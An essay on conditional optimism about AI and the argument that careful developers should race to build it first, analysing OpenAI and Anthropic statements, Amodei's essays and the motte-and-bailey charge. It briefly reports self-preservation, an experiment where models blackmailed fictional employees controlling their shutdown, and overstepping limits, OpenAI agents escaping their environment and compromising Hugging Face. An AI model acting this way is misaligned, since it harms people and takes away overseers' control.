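# Conditional AI optimism as a justification for racing to build first

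## Conditional optimism and the argument for building first

Conditional optimism about artificial intelligence (AI) is the view that advanced AI will be very good for humanity if some condition holds, usually that its makers build it safely and governments manage it well. The companies building the most capable AI systems often express this view. Several of them use it to support the build-first argument: the benefits are enormous if someone builds AI well, others would build it less carefully, and so a careful company should get there first. Conditional optimism is a claim about a possible future, so a good deal else has to be true before it supports this advice about what to do now.

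### Optimism with an "if" in it

The economist Paul Romer explained the phrase "conditional optimism" while writing about natural resources and climate change, not AI. *Conditional Optimism* (Romer, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of optimism. A complacent optimist is like a child waiting for presents, while a conditional optimist is more like a child planning a treehouse, who thinks it could turn out very well with wood, nails and help from a few friends. In Romer's economic version, if policy steers innovation towards beneficial discoveries and away from harmful ones, people can end extreme poverty and begin to undo the damage to nature. Romer wanted people to work on meeting that condition, and thought that pessimism mostly produces denial and apathy.

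Two years later the policy researcher Miles Brundage (2018) applied the phrase to AI in *Scaling Up Humanity*, one of four opinion pieces in the European Parliament's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018). Brundage describes large benefits. AI could speed up science and most other work, help states monitor and keep agreements, and free people from jobs they do not want. These benefits depend on demanding conditions. People would have to learn how to make AI systems pursue the goals they want without resisting human control, prevent an undue concentration of wealth and power, and avoid risky development races, in which developers neglect safety to gain an advantage. The rest of the essay openly assumes that humanity has met these conditions and examines only the benefits. Brundage does not predict that this will happen, or claim to know that humans will survive to enjoy the benefits.

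So Brundage's condition includes avoiding a reckless race. Anyone who cites benefits like these as a reason to race is relying on a promise whose conditions include not racing, or at least not cutting corners while racing.

In the same collection, the computer scientist Peter Bentley comes close to unconditional optimism. He holds that intelligence is very hard to build and test, that AI will therefore never escape its makers' control, and that it will adapt to human needs much as crops and pets have. He wants safety rules for things like driverless cars, but sees no catastrophe that humanity must first avoid.

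Pessimists think that AI will probably go badly, but for different reasons. Some believe that nobody can meet the condition. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a scenario in which safety is essentially unsolvable and people must not develop very advanced AI at all. Others believe that people could meet the condition but may well fail to, which is compatible with conditional optimism. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (September 2026). A person can accept that estimate and still expect AI to do great good if things go right.

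### The build-first argument and its vocabulary

The argument for building first has three premises. Advanced AI will bring enormous benefits if its makers build it safely, somebody will build it soon whatever any one company decides, and the others who might get there first would take less care. The conclusion is that a careful developer should build it before they do.

The argument is important because Anthropic, an AI developer, makes it. In 2023 the company wrote that it was not confident AI would go well, and warned that competitive races could push companies or nations into deploying untrustworthy systems. It also held that a safety-minded organisation had to work with the largest models, because some of the worst dangers might appear only in them. Few industries talk about their own product this way. If the argument is sound, it gives people who fear a technology a good reason to build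 it, but if it is unsound, they lose one of their main reasons for continuing. Axios reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had concluded that the argument was unsound, had left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

A frontier developer is a company or state project building AI at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Alignment means getting an AI system to act on the goals and values its makers intend, including in situations its training did not cover. Anthropic explains why this is difficult by comparing people who check a system more competent than themselves to chess novices, who cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves. In the build-first argument, a "careful" developer is usually one that works hard on alignment and would hold a system back if that work fell short.

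Racing means developing more capable AI faster than one otherwise would, in order to match or beat a rival. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) more narrowly, as making decisions about frontier AI mainly out of a wish to reach AGI faster than others. They define AGI as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Under either definition, a company can be ahead without racing, simply because it is good at the work.

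Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human help. It matters to the argument for building first because it could turn a small lead into a very large one. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which is a step toward recursive self-improvement.

There are two ways to slow AI development. In a unilateral pause, one developer stops or delays its work whatever its rivals do. OpenAI partly did this in 2026, when it paused some of its frontier development after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In a coordinated slowdown, several developers or states slow down under an agreement or a common rule.

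A small payoff table from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum shows why the difference matters. Its numbers show only the order in which someone who favours racing would rank the outcomes.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing (4 beats 3, and 2 beats 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although both could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If both are racing, A drops from 2 to 0 by pausing alone, but both rise from 2 to 3 if they slow down together. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". That is an objection to pausing alone, and it counts against a coordinated slowdown only so far as it implies that China would refuse one. Dung and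 Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the table as a picture of reality. They think it undercounts the risk of catastrophe that racing adds, and that one side's choice affects whether the other races.

### Who is racing in late 2026

Three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have the strongest public models, and the first two are very close. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reported scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra was ahead in mathematics and Fable in software engineering. Both companies have since released successors, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) ranked those two at the top of the index in November. Results on a different benchmark were similar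 that month. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks from fields such as chip design and finance, but found it poor at software engineering.

Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) were about eight points, or four months, behind the best closed ones. At that rate, a two-point lead is worth roughly one month.

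China's distance from the frontier is harder to pin down, partly because people measure different things. Epoch AI finds that American developers have made every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap as effectively closed. It draws on the Arena leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic had a rating of 1,503 and Alibaba, the highest-rated Chinese developer, had 1,449. By the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58% of the time. That margin is narrow, but most people's questions don't test the limits of a frontier model, so Epoch's measure is probably the better guide to who will reach the most powerful systems first.

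News coverage differs on whether China is catching up with the U.S. in AI. Associated Press' *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.* (2026) appeared in September. By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). That lag is still well within the range Epoch has recorded. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three leading companies with a changing group of dozens in China, so a slowdown at one Chinese company might change little.

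Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that China does not yet appear determined to race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and that American talk of a race could provoke one. The Associated Press, by contrast, describes China and the United States as already racing, even as both voice concerns.

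A careful American company's closest rival is another American company, about a month away, that also professes to care about safety, so fear of China cannot explain much of the hurry between them. A seven-month lead over China would give the American companies some time for caution, provided they did not use it up competing with each other.

### What the "if" leaves open

Paul Romer illustrates conditional optimism with a child who thinks he could build a treehouse if he had wood, nails and helpers. Conditional optimism about AI is likewise the view that AI could turn out well if certain conditions are met. That view may be right, but it doesn't show how likely those conditions are to be met or who should control the technology. It gives even less support for racing to build AI because competitors plan to build it too.

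The claim "If AI's makers build it well, the result will be wonderful" can be true whether the chance that they build it well is 95% or 5%. It also contains no information about who should build it.

A little arithmetic makes the gap precise. Let G be the value of AI going well and B the value of it going badly. Let p be the chance that it goes well if a careful developer races, and q the chance if that developer does something else, such as pausing or pressing for an agreement. Racing is then worth pG + (1 − p)B, the alternative is worth qG + (1 − q)B, and the difference between them is

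(p − q)(G − B).

Conditional optimism is the claim that G is very large. A larger G makes the choice matter more, but which choice is right depends on whether p is bigger than q. A huge G is a powerful reason to race if racing raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, and an equally powerful reason not to if racing lowers it from 60% to 50%. This simple comparison leaves out what is lost by waiting, and it treats a good outcome as equally good whoever brings it about.

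There are good reasons to think that racing changes the odds of a good outcome, sometimes for the worse. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers: the rival may win anyway, the contest may lead to war, or humanity may lose control of the AI. However, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge an argument that alignment research depends on having frontier systems to study, in which case slowing down might improve safety less than it seems to.

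Getting from conditional optimism to building first requires linking premises. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count four in the version that concerns nations: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it gains a decisive advantage, enough to dominate everyone else; a country's security and prosperity depend on who controls it; and some other actor is racing or is likely to. These premises concern self-interest. They point out that a moral case for racing also needs the premise that this particular racer's victory would be much better for the world. Developers who argue for building first are making a moral case, so they need that premise too, and it has to hold after accounting for how their own racing affects other actors' racing.

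Brundage goes one step beyond the bare conditional by adopting the working hypothesis that humanity needs AI to get the benefits the essay describes. Brundage also opposes the view that AI is too risky for anyone to develop. These positions give a reason for somebody to build AI eventually, but not to hurry or to prefer one builder over another. The build-first argument may still be right, but its linking premises need separate evidence, because the size of the benefits does not support them.

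### Questions for judging the argument

Anyone who wants to judge the build-first argument has to answer roughly these questions, in this order:

1. Which linking premises do developers actually use to get from a possible good future to building AI themselves?
2. When critics challenge the recommendation to race, do developers defend it, or do they retreat to the modest claim that a good future is possible (the move known as a motte-and-bailey)?
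3. Does a larger benefit favour speed, because waiting costs more, or delay, because there is more to lose?
4. How much more careful than its rivals must a developer be before its joining the race makes a good outcome more likely?
5. Has the presence of careful developers at the frontier made AI safer so far?
6. What did those developers do when their own safety conditions became costly?
7. How much is a promise to slow down worth if it holds only when rivals slow down too?
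8. Which parts of the argument survive all this, and what evidence would settle the rest?

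## How developers get from a possible good future to building AI themselves

The short version of the build-first argument skips two steps. A developer's extra care achieves nothing unless it makes success more likely, and a careful developer does no good at the frontier unless it can change something by being there. The full argument goes like this:

1. AI will bring enormous benefits if its makers build it well.
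2. Somebody will build it soon, whatever we do.
3. The others who might build it would take less care.
4. A developer at the frontier can improve the outcome.
5. We are more likely than the others to build it well.

Therefore we should build it, and stay ahead.

Premises 3 and 5 are different claims, because a company can take more care than its rivals and still be no more likely to succeed, for instance if nobody knows how to align the system they are all building. The conclusion also contains two pieces of advice, to build AI near the frontier and to be in front. A company can have good reason to do the first without having any reason to do the second.

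A reader can find this argument in a developer's text by starting with what the developer recommends and looking for the sentences that supply each premise. Developers argue for some premises, state others without argument, and leave some for the reader to fill in. Checking who "we" refers to also helps, because since 2015 the word has meant a non-profit, a company and an alliance of countries.

### OpenAI's founders in 2015

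On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about AI. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the message, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman. Altman thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would pay researchers as a start-up would, with a non-profit holding the technology for the world. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

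This argument for building first contains no optimism, since Altman doesn't mention any benefits of AI. He states that AI is coming without arguing for it or saying when, and he implies that it would be bad if Google built it first without explaining why. The only reason he gives for thinking the new project would do better is who would own the result. His reasoning would be just as good or bad if AI were purely a danger that somebody was bound to create.

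The claim that AI is "going to happen anyway" also leaves open when it will happen, even if nobody can stop humanity from building it. Altman hoped to hire many of the top 50 or so people in the field, and a project like that could make AI arrive sooner and give Google a reason to hurry.

A month later, Altman sent Musk a more definite plan in an email of 24 June, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. The mission would be to create "the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals. Five people would govern the project and decide how to use the technology when it was unclear what would be good for the world. Altman also suggested waiting until the lab was under way to release a letter about regulation. Musk agreed to all of these proposals.

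OpenAI's public launch announcement that December sounded much less like a race (OpenAI, 2015). It began with conditional optimism, saying that human-level AI could benefit society enormously but do just as much damage if people built or used it incorrectly. OpenAI declined to predict when such AI would arrive, but said that when it did, the world would need "a leading research institution" that put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. OpenAI hoped to become that kind of institution. As a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges, it would not have to earn a return.

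OpenAI's launch statement included premises 1, 4 and 5 but didn't mention rivals. Fortune (2015) named some on launch day, reading the statement as a worry that commercial interests guided AI research at companies like Google and Facebook. OpenAI also promised to share any patents, encourage its researchers to publish, and collaborate freely, which fits poorly with trying to win a race. Someone who had seen only the launch statement could have agreed with it without concluding that OpenAI should build advanced AI before Google.

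### Anthropic's case for working at the frontier

In 2023 Anthropic argued for two of the premises, one of which was that powerful AI might come soon. The computation used to train the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, and the company expected a further thousandfold increase over the next five years. From trends like these it put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%, which is modest but high enough that people should prepare. Anthropic did not argue that AI would arrive at the same speed whatever the company did. It said it might prefer a transition lasting centuries, but it treated the actual pace more or less as a given to prepare for.

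The other premise was that safety research needs frontier models. Anthropic worried that the worst dangers might appear only in large models, and it gave three other reasons. Some safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other, work only on large models. Researchers need to see how their methods change as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, only work on large models can provide compelling evidence of it. Using another company's model through an ordinary customer account isn't enough, because researchers need to retrain the model and study its insides.

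These are good reasons for safety researchers to have deep access to frontier models, but weaker reasons for their employer to be in the lead. A model a few months behind the best one is still very large. Anthropic at first acted on this difference. It trained the first Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began releasing it only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk. It also generally didn't publish its capabilities work, to avoid speeding up the field. In 2023 the company's position was closer to building models that keep up with the best than to building ones that stay ahead.

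Anthropic offered less support for the claims about care. It referred to "the most safety-conscious research efforts" without saying which efforts were less so. It also planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards, an idea that became its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic described conditions under which it would want AI development to stop. If safety proved unsolvable, its job would be to provide evidence of this and warn others. If safety was close to unsolvable, the world might halt AI progress while researchers worked on it. However, the company also warned that a hopeless situation might look hopeful until very powerful AI existed, in which case proof that it should not have been built would come only afterward. Anthropic said it would therefore assume that it might be in the hopeless situation until it had sufficient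 evidence otherwise. This is a demanding standard, and the company did not say what evidence would meet it.

Three years later the reasoning had changed. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, calls the company's strategy "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers less focused on safety. The claim about rivals is now explicit, though the document gives no evidence for it, and AI's arrival is now a condition of the argument rather than an assertion.

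Anthropic also gives a broader reason for being at the frontier, which is that commercial success lets it study frontier models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. Wanting influence through commercial success gives a company a reason to stay ahead, whereas a company that only wanted models to study could do so while a few months behind.

Askell and colleagues concede that a wiser and better-coordinated civilisation would develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, and that many good and reasonable people disagree with Anthropic's strategy. They describe the strategy as a bet that taking part is better than abstaining. But a company could also take part more slowly, or use its influence mainly to get an agreement. Either might do more good than taking part at full speed, even if full speed is better than staying out.

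### A coalition of democracies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a much fuller account of the benefits in October 2024. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what the world might look like "if everything goes right". He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work on its own for weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He thinks people could defeat most diseases and lift billions out of poverty within five to ten years of its arrival.

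Amodei also says that market forces make AI's basic development and many of its benefits seem inevitable unless the risks derail everything, while the risks depend on what people do. He means this to explain why Anthropic talks more about risks than benefits. But if those benefits are coming anyway, Anthropic can't count them as its own contribution when it argues for building first, and can claim only that it makes disaster less likely.

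Amodei's case for staying ahead is about countries, and he makes it in a passage on war and peace. He sees no strong reason to think AI will automatically advance democracy, and he fears autocrats could use it for surveillance and propaganda. His "current guess" at a solution is an "entente strategy", which he credits to a forthcoming paper from the research organisation RAND. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear lead, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, "scaling quickly" and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Eventually, even the coalition's worst adversaries might find it better to accept this bargain than to compete.

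This is racing by almost any definition. The "we" who should build first are now the democracies, and the less careful builders are autocracies. Amodei gives a real argument that an autocracy would use powerful AI badly, but no argument that democracies would be better at making AI do what its makers intend. He mostly sets that problem aside because his essay is meant to imagine success. He therefore pictures the coalition scaling quickly in a world where alignment works, although scaling quickly is one of the things that could make alignment fail.

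The physicist Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy is against America's own security interests, because if the United States fights China in a race to AGI "the only winners will be machines". Amodei and Tegmark could agree entirely about Chinese censorship and surveillance and still disagree about the strategy, because their disagreement depends on how likely the winner is to control the AI it has built.

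### "Fundamentally untenable"

By January 2026, Amodei was writing about the risks of AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Near the end of the essay, he takes ten sentences to explain why he doesn't propose stopping AI and what he proposes instead. This is the fullest defence of premise 2 in any of these texts.

He begins by saying that the last few years should have made clear that stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, is "fundamentally untenable". Companies and governments did not slow down in those years, but this doesn't establish that they couldn't have. He has to argue for that in the sentences that follow.

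In the second sentence, Amodei says the formula for powerful AI is so simple that AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation. This suggests that many people could build it if they had the computation. But earlier in the essay he calls chips and chip-making tools the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and governments can slow a technology with a bottleneck more easily than one that requires only a formula.

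Next he suggests that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor, or even learned to control fire. This may be true, but it has little to do with timing. AI that became inevitable in 1947 could still arrive in 2027 or 2057, and the later date would give researchers 30 more years to work on alignment.

The fourth sentence claims that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast". This is the best-supported claim in the passage, since the two leading American companies are about a month apart. It is a strong objection to one company pausing alone as a way to slow AI overall. It also means that no single company brings the benefits forward by much, so a company's case for building has to rest almost entirely on being more careful than the others.

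The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, objects to the argument that "if one company doesn't achieve it, another will". It thinks this makes AI seem inevitable when it isn't and gives governments an excuse to do nothing. Each company may still be right that its rivals would go ahead without it, but in a prisoner's dilemma they can all be right about this and together keep the race going, unless a law binds them all.

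In his fifth sentence, Amodei considers such a law. He says that if all companies in democratic countries stopped or slowed, by agreement or regulation, authoritarian countries would keep going. "Authoritarian countries" here means mainly China, since he says most of the others are not leading developers. Stopping and slowing are very different policies. China would overtake the democracies if they stopped for good, but probably not if they slowed by three months, since it lags by seven months on average.

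In the sixth sentence, Amodei says he can't see how anyone could convince those countries to stop, given AI's economic and military value and the lack of any meaningful way to enforce an agreement. Governments could try to create a way to enforce one. Amodei also sees some chance of global restraint on biological weapons, because even dictatorships don't want massive bioterrorist attacks. Presumably they don't want an AI that overthrows them either. He could reply that AI is worth far more to a dictator than biological weapons are, which is a fair reason to expect an agreement on AI to be harder to reach.

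The last four sentences set out a way to get "a slight moderation" in the pace. Democracies would deny autocracies chips and chip-making equipment for a few years, after which, according to a footnote, the autocracies will make their own. The resulting buffer would let the democracies build AI more carefully and still win comfortably. A common legal framework would then handle the race between companies inside the democracies.

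So Amodei thinks slowing AI is feasible when one side forces it on the other. This is consistent with his earlier claim, because he ruled out only stopping AI and slowing it *substantially*, but he doesn't say how big the buffer would be. Suppose, for illustration, that chip controls stretched a seven-month lead to 24 months, and that a 12-month lead was enough to win comfortably. The democracies could then spend the other 12 months on safety. No single company could do this, because if the leader took an extra 12 months for safety while a rival one month behind carried on, the leader would end up 11 months behind.

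The argument therefore depends mostly on the common legal framework, which Amodei covers in one sentence. Elsewhere in the essay he says that legislation is the only solution to commercial pressure, but the laws he had supported by then, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are about transparency and don't require anyone to slow down. He also reports that American policymakers had largely rejected his proposals on chips and regulation. Without those policies, the buffer is smaller and nobody has to use it for safety. Amodei makes a reasonable case for adopting them, but he doesn't show that companies should keep racing if governments refuse. He returned to the question of how fast to develop AI in later essays.

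### Two meanings of "careful"

The five premises get very uneven support from the people who rely on them.

| Text | 1. Benefits | 2. Coming soon anyway | 3. Others less careful | 4. Frontier helps | 5. We would do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's email, May 2015 | Left out | Stated, without "soon" | Hinted | Left out | Hinted |
| OpenAI's launch, December 2015 | Stated | Assumed, without "soon" | Left out | Stated | Stated |
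| Anthropic, 2023 | Barely mentioned | "Soon" argued, "anyway" assumed | Hinted | Argued | Hinted |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Argued | Stated | Argued, of autocracies | Argued, of democracies | Stated, of democracies |
| Askell and colleagues, January 2026 | Stated | Put as an "if" | Stated | Argued briefly | Implied |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Stated | Argued | Argued | Argued, mainly of democracies | Partly argued |

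The benefits of AI hardly appear in Altman's email or Anthropic's 2023 case, two of the most direct arguments for building it. Both are based mainly on danger and rivals. The claims about who is careful matter more than the benefits, and they are hard to assess because "careful" has two meanings.

A developer can be careful about engineering, by making sure its AI does what it should, or about power, by making sure whoever controls the AI answers to other people and can't use it to dominate them. Altman had both in mind in June 2015, when he called a future with widely distributed AI the "safest" and added that safety more generally should be a first-class requirement.

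OpenAI's founders worried a great deal that AI would give one person or company too much power. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk in 2016 saying that it would be "really bad news" if Google's AI lab DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017, less than two years after OpenAI was founded as a trustworthy alternative to Google, two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, raised the same worry about Musk. In an email that Internal Tech Emails also reproduces, they shared his fear that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and concluded that it would be a bad idea to give Musk a structure in which he could become a dictator himself. They also admitted that the prospect of financial returns had been driving their own decisions.

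Evidence about engineering comes from tests, accidents, and the time and money a company gives up for safety. Amodei reports that Anthropic's filters, which block help with biological weapons, account for nearly 5% of the cost of running some of its models. He also says that some AI companies have been disturbingly negligent about the sexualisation of children by their models, which makes him doubt that they would deal with the risk of AI acting on its own. This is real but indirect evidence that some rivals are less careful, and he acknowledges that some other companies have filters too.

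He also reports contrary evidence from an experiment in which Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its shutdown button. Models from the other major developers often did the same. Any extra care Anthropic had taken was not enough to prevent this behaviour. The most careful company in the race may not build much safer models, so premise 5 needs its own evidence.

Evidence about power is different, and concerns elections, courts, company boards, and rules about who may give an AI orders. Amodei lists the actors he most fears might use AI to seize power, starting with the most worrying: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with competitive AI, other non-democratic countries with large datacentres, and AI companies. He admits that it is awkward for the head of an AI company to include AI companies. His list supports keeping the Chinese government from winning, but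 it can't be used to decide whether Anthropic should beat OpenAI, since both are American companies under the same laws.

Care in building AI safely can also conflict with care about who builds it. Amodei says that taking time to build AI safely is in "genuine tension" with keeping democracies ahead. Who built the AI matters little if alignment fails. But good engineering by a dictatorship is hardly reassuring, because successful alignment would give a dictator who wins the race an obedient AI.

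Suppose that in a fast race democracies have a 90% chance of winning, and alignment has a 60% chance of working whoever wins. The chance of both is 54%. If a slower pace cut democracies' chance of winning to 70% but raised alignment's chance of working to 80%, the chance of both would be 56%. These numbers are invented, and small changes would reverse the result. But a developer who says that "the careful side" must win needs to estimate both the chance that democracies win and the chance that alignment works, and evidence about China's government can only partly inform one of those estimates.

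## How to tell whether the argument is a motte-and-bailey

Some critics suspect that developers get people to agree that AI could cure most diseases, then let them feel they have also agreed that a particular company should build it as fast as possible. Developers who rely on this confusion are using a motte-and-bailey: they make a strong claim, retreat to a modest one when challenged, then return to the strong claim as if they had defended it. The accusation is hard to prove, because a developer can sincerely believe both claims, and can argue badly for racing without hiding anything.

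### A castle and a quack remedy

The term "motte-and-bailey" comes from the philosopher Nicholas Shackel's *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005). In a motte-and-bailey castle, the motte is a stone tower on a mound, unpleasant to live in but easy to defend. The bailey is the desirable land around it, protected only by a ditch. The defenders retreat to the tower when a serious attack comes and return to the land when the attackers give up. In an argument, the bailey is the claim a speaker wants to make, and the motte is a duller claim that is much easier to defend.

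Shackel was attacking postmodernist philosophers, who in his view survived refutation by moving back and forth like this. The simplest way to do this is with what he calls a Troll's Truism, a slightly ambiguous sentence that is trivially true on one reading and exciting but false on another. For instance, the sociologists Berger and Luckmann called a book *The Social Construction of Reality* but explained early on that they meant the construction of beliefs.

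An ambiguous sentence about AI can serve as both the motte and the bailey. "We should build AI safely" can mean that anyone who builds AI should do it safely, which few people dispute. It can also mean that *we* should build AI, and should do it safely. People can agree with a developer that safety is important without agreeing that it should build AI at all.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who made the term popular, gives the example of quack remedies in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014). A seller tells patients that a remedy cures cancer. When a sceptic produces evidence that it doesn't, the seller replies that people need hope, and that even a placebo can relieve stress. The sceptic can hardly deny this and goes away, and the seller goes back to telling patients that the remedy cures cancer. The return to the original claim makes this a trick, because the sceptic would have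 won if the seller had dropped that claim.

Alexander thinks the trick works because people argue about vague topics, such as whether quackery is okay, instead of specific claims, such as whether a particular remedy cures cancer. He also describes the reverse tactic, "weak-manning", which is attacking an opponent's silliest real ally instead of the opponent. People who know both terms can accuse each other indefinitely, with one side saying its opponents are hiding behind the claim that is easiest to defend, and the other saying its critics are attacking a claim only fools make.

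Shackel objected in 2014 to people calling the motte-and-bailey a fallacy. A fallacy is a bad step in a single argument, whereas a motte-and-bailey doctrine is a body of claims, some easy to defend and some not. People can commit many fallacies with such a doctrine, the crudest being to argue that the strong claim is true because the modest one is. But different people can also defend different parts of it. If they all profess the same doctrine, critics can fairly hold this against them even if none of them has made a bad argument.

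Shackel wrote in 2005 that diagnosing a doctrine as a motte-and-bailey is "invariably fatal" to it. The blog post *A Motte and Bailey Ambiguity* (2016) finds obscurities in Shackel's account that complicate strong statements like this one. The diagnosis can discredit a particular defence, but the claim may still be true. Even if a developer had won every debate by switching claims, it might still be true that the developer should build AI first, but someone would need to argue for it properly.

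### Four tests

The modest claim is that a very good future is possible if developers build AI well. The strong claim is that a particular developer should build it now, and fast. Calling the argument a motte-and-bailey accuses the developer of using the modest claim to protect the strong one from criticism. Showing that the developer believes both claims, or that the strong one is false, doesn't prove this.

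A quick way to find out which claim a developer needs is to grant the modest one and see what remains to be explained. Someone can agree that AI may end most diseases, and a frontier developer will still have to say why it is training a more powerful model this year. So developers do need the strong claim, or something close to it. Four tests help to show whether they are sheltering it:

1. **Retreat.** When someone challenges the strong claim, does the speaker answer with the modest one?
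2. **Return.** Does the speaker later make the strong claim again, as though that answer had defended it?
3. **Same speaker.** Is one person or organisation doing both?
4. **Open premises.** Does the speaker argue openly for the linking premises, such as that AI is coming anyway and that rivals are less careful?

The case is about as clear as it gets when one speaker retreats to the modest claim, later returns to the strong one, and never argues for the premises linking them. A speaker who doesn't return to the strong claim may have changed their mind. Someone who has changed their mind drops the strong claim or admits it was wrong, while someone making a motte-and-bailey argument insists that they meant the modest claim all along. An essay about AI's benefits isn't a retreat merely because it doesn't mention rivals, since nobody may have asked about them yet.

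Arguing openly for a premise doesn't make it good, but it lets critics see and attack it, which a motte-and-bailey is supposed to prevent.

### Three cases

The first case is Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, dates to 26 January 2026. Near the start, Amodei expresses conditional optimism: humanity's odds are good if people act "decisively and carefully", and a hugely better world lies on the other side. But when he considers whether people should stop or slow AI, he replies that other companies and China would carry on, not that the benefits are too good to miss. He treats the benefits mainly as an obstacle to restraint, since he thinks AI is so "glittering" a prize that civilisation will struggle to restrain it at all. He argues briefly for the linking premises and never retreats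 to the conditional optimism alone.

Amodei rules out slowing AI "substantially" but supports a "slight moderation", without quantifying either. This would let him retreat when challenged. He could tell a critic who asked for a slowdown that it was impossible, then say he had favored one all along if another critic showed it was feasible. The essay doesn't show him doing this, and he could rule it out by saying how many months of delay he would count as substantial.

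The second case is a real challenge and response. In September 2026, a few days after Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, Amodei published a plan for slowing down. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, he praised AI's benefits but said that fully addressing the risks "requires even more prudence". He then gave up part of the strong claim, although praising the benefits just after such an accusation looks like the start of a retreat. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), he calls the technology's growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down".

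*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Amodei now thinks slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and might greatly improve safety. He has changed his mind since January if this means a substantial slowdown, but not if it means a slight moderation. Either way, he stated his position publicly and argued for it, so this is much closer to a concession than to a motte-and-bailey.

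It is harder to say whether he later returned to the strong claim. Anthropic had released a more capable model by November, but his plan relied on companies and governments acting together, so he could keep building in the meantime without contradicting himself. The release also shows only what the company is doing, and readers need his words to know how he defends it.

OpenAI's founding is a third case, but it was not a motte-and-bailey. In a private email in May 2015, Altman made the strong claim that someone should beat Google to advanced AI. OpenAI's launch statement that December did not mention rivals. This was not a retreat, because nobody had challenged the strong claim. It was concealment, or at least tact, and outsiders could not have detected it until the email came out in a lawsuit, because the four tests work only on public statements.

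None of the three cases is a clear motte-and-bailey. One has open premises and no retreat, another has something like a concession, and the third has hidden premises but no challenge. Three cases are too few to show that developers in general avoid the tactic, and they don't include what company representatives say in meetings with investors and legislators, where a retreat would be harder to catch.

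### Unequal standards of evidence

The critics' best evidence is how developers treat their premises. The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", a goal so abstract and absolute that it takes priority over every other. One of its examples is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate, arguing that people aren't set up to coordinate on climate change. On this reasoning, the world should build more data centres because AGI has the best chance of solving the problem.

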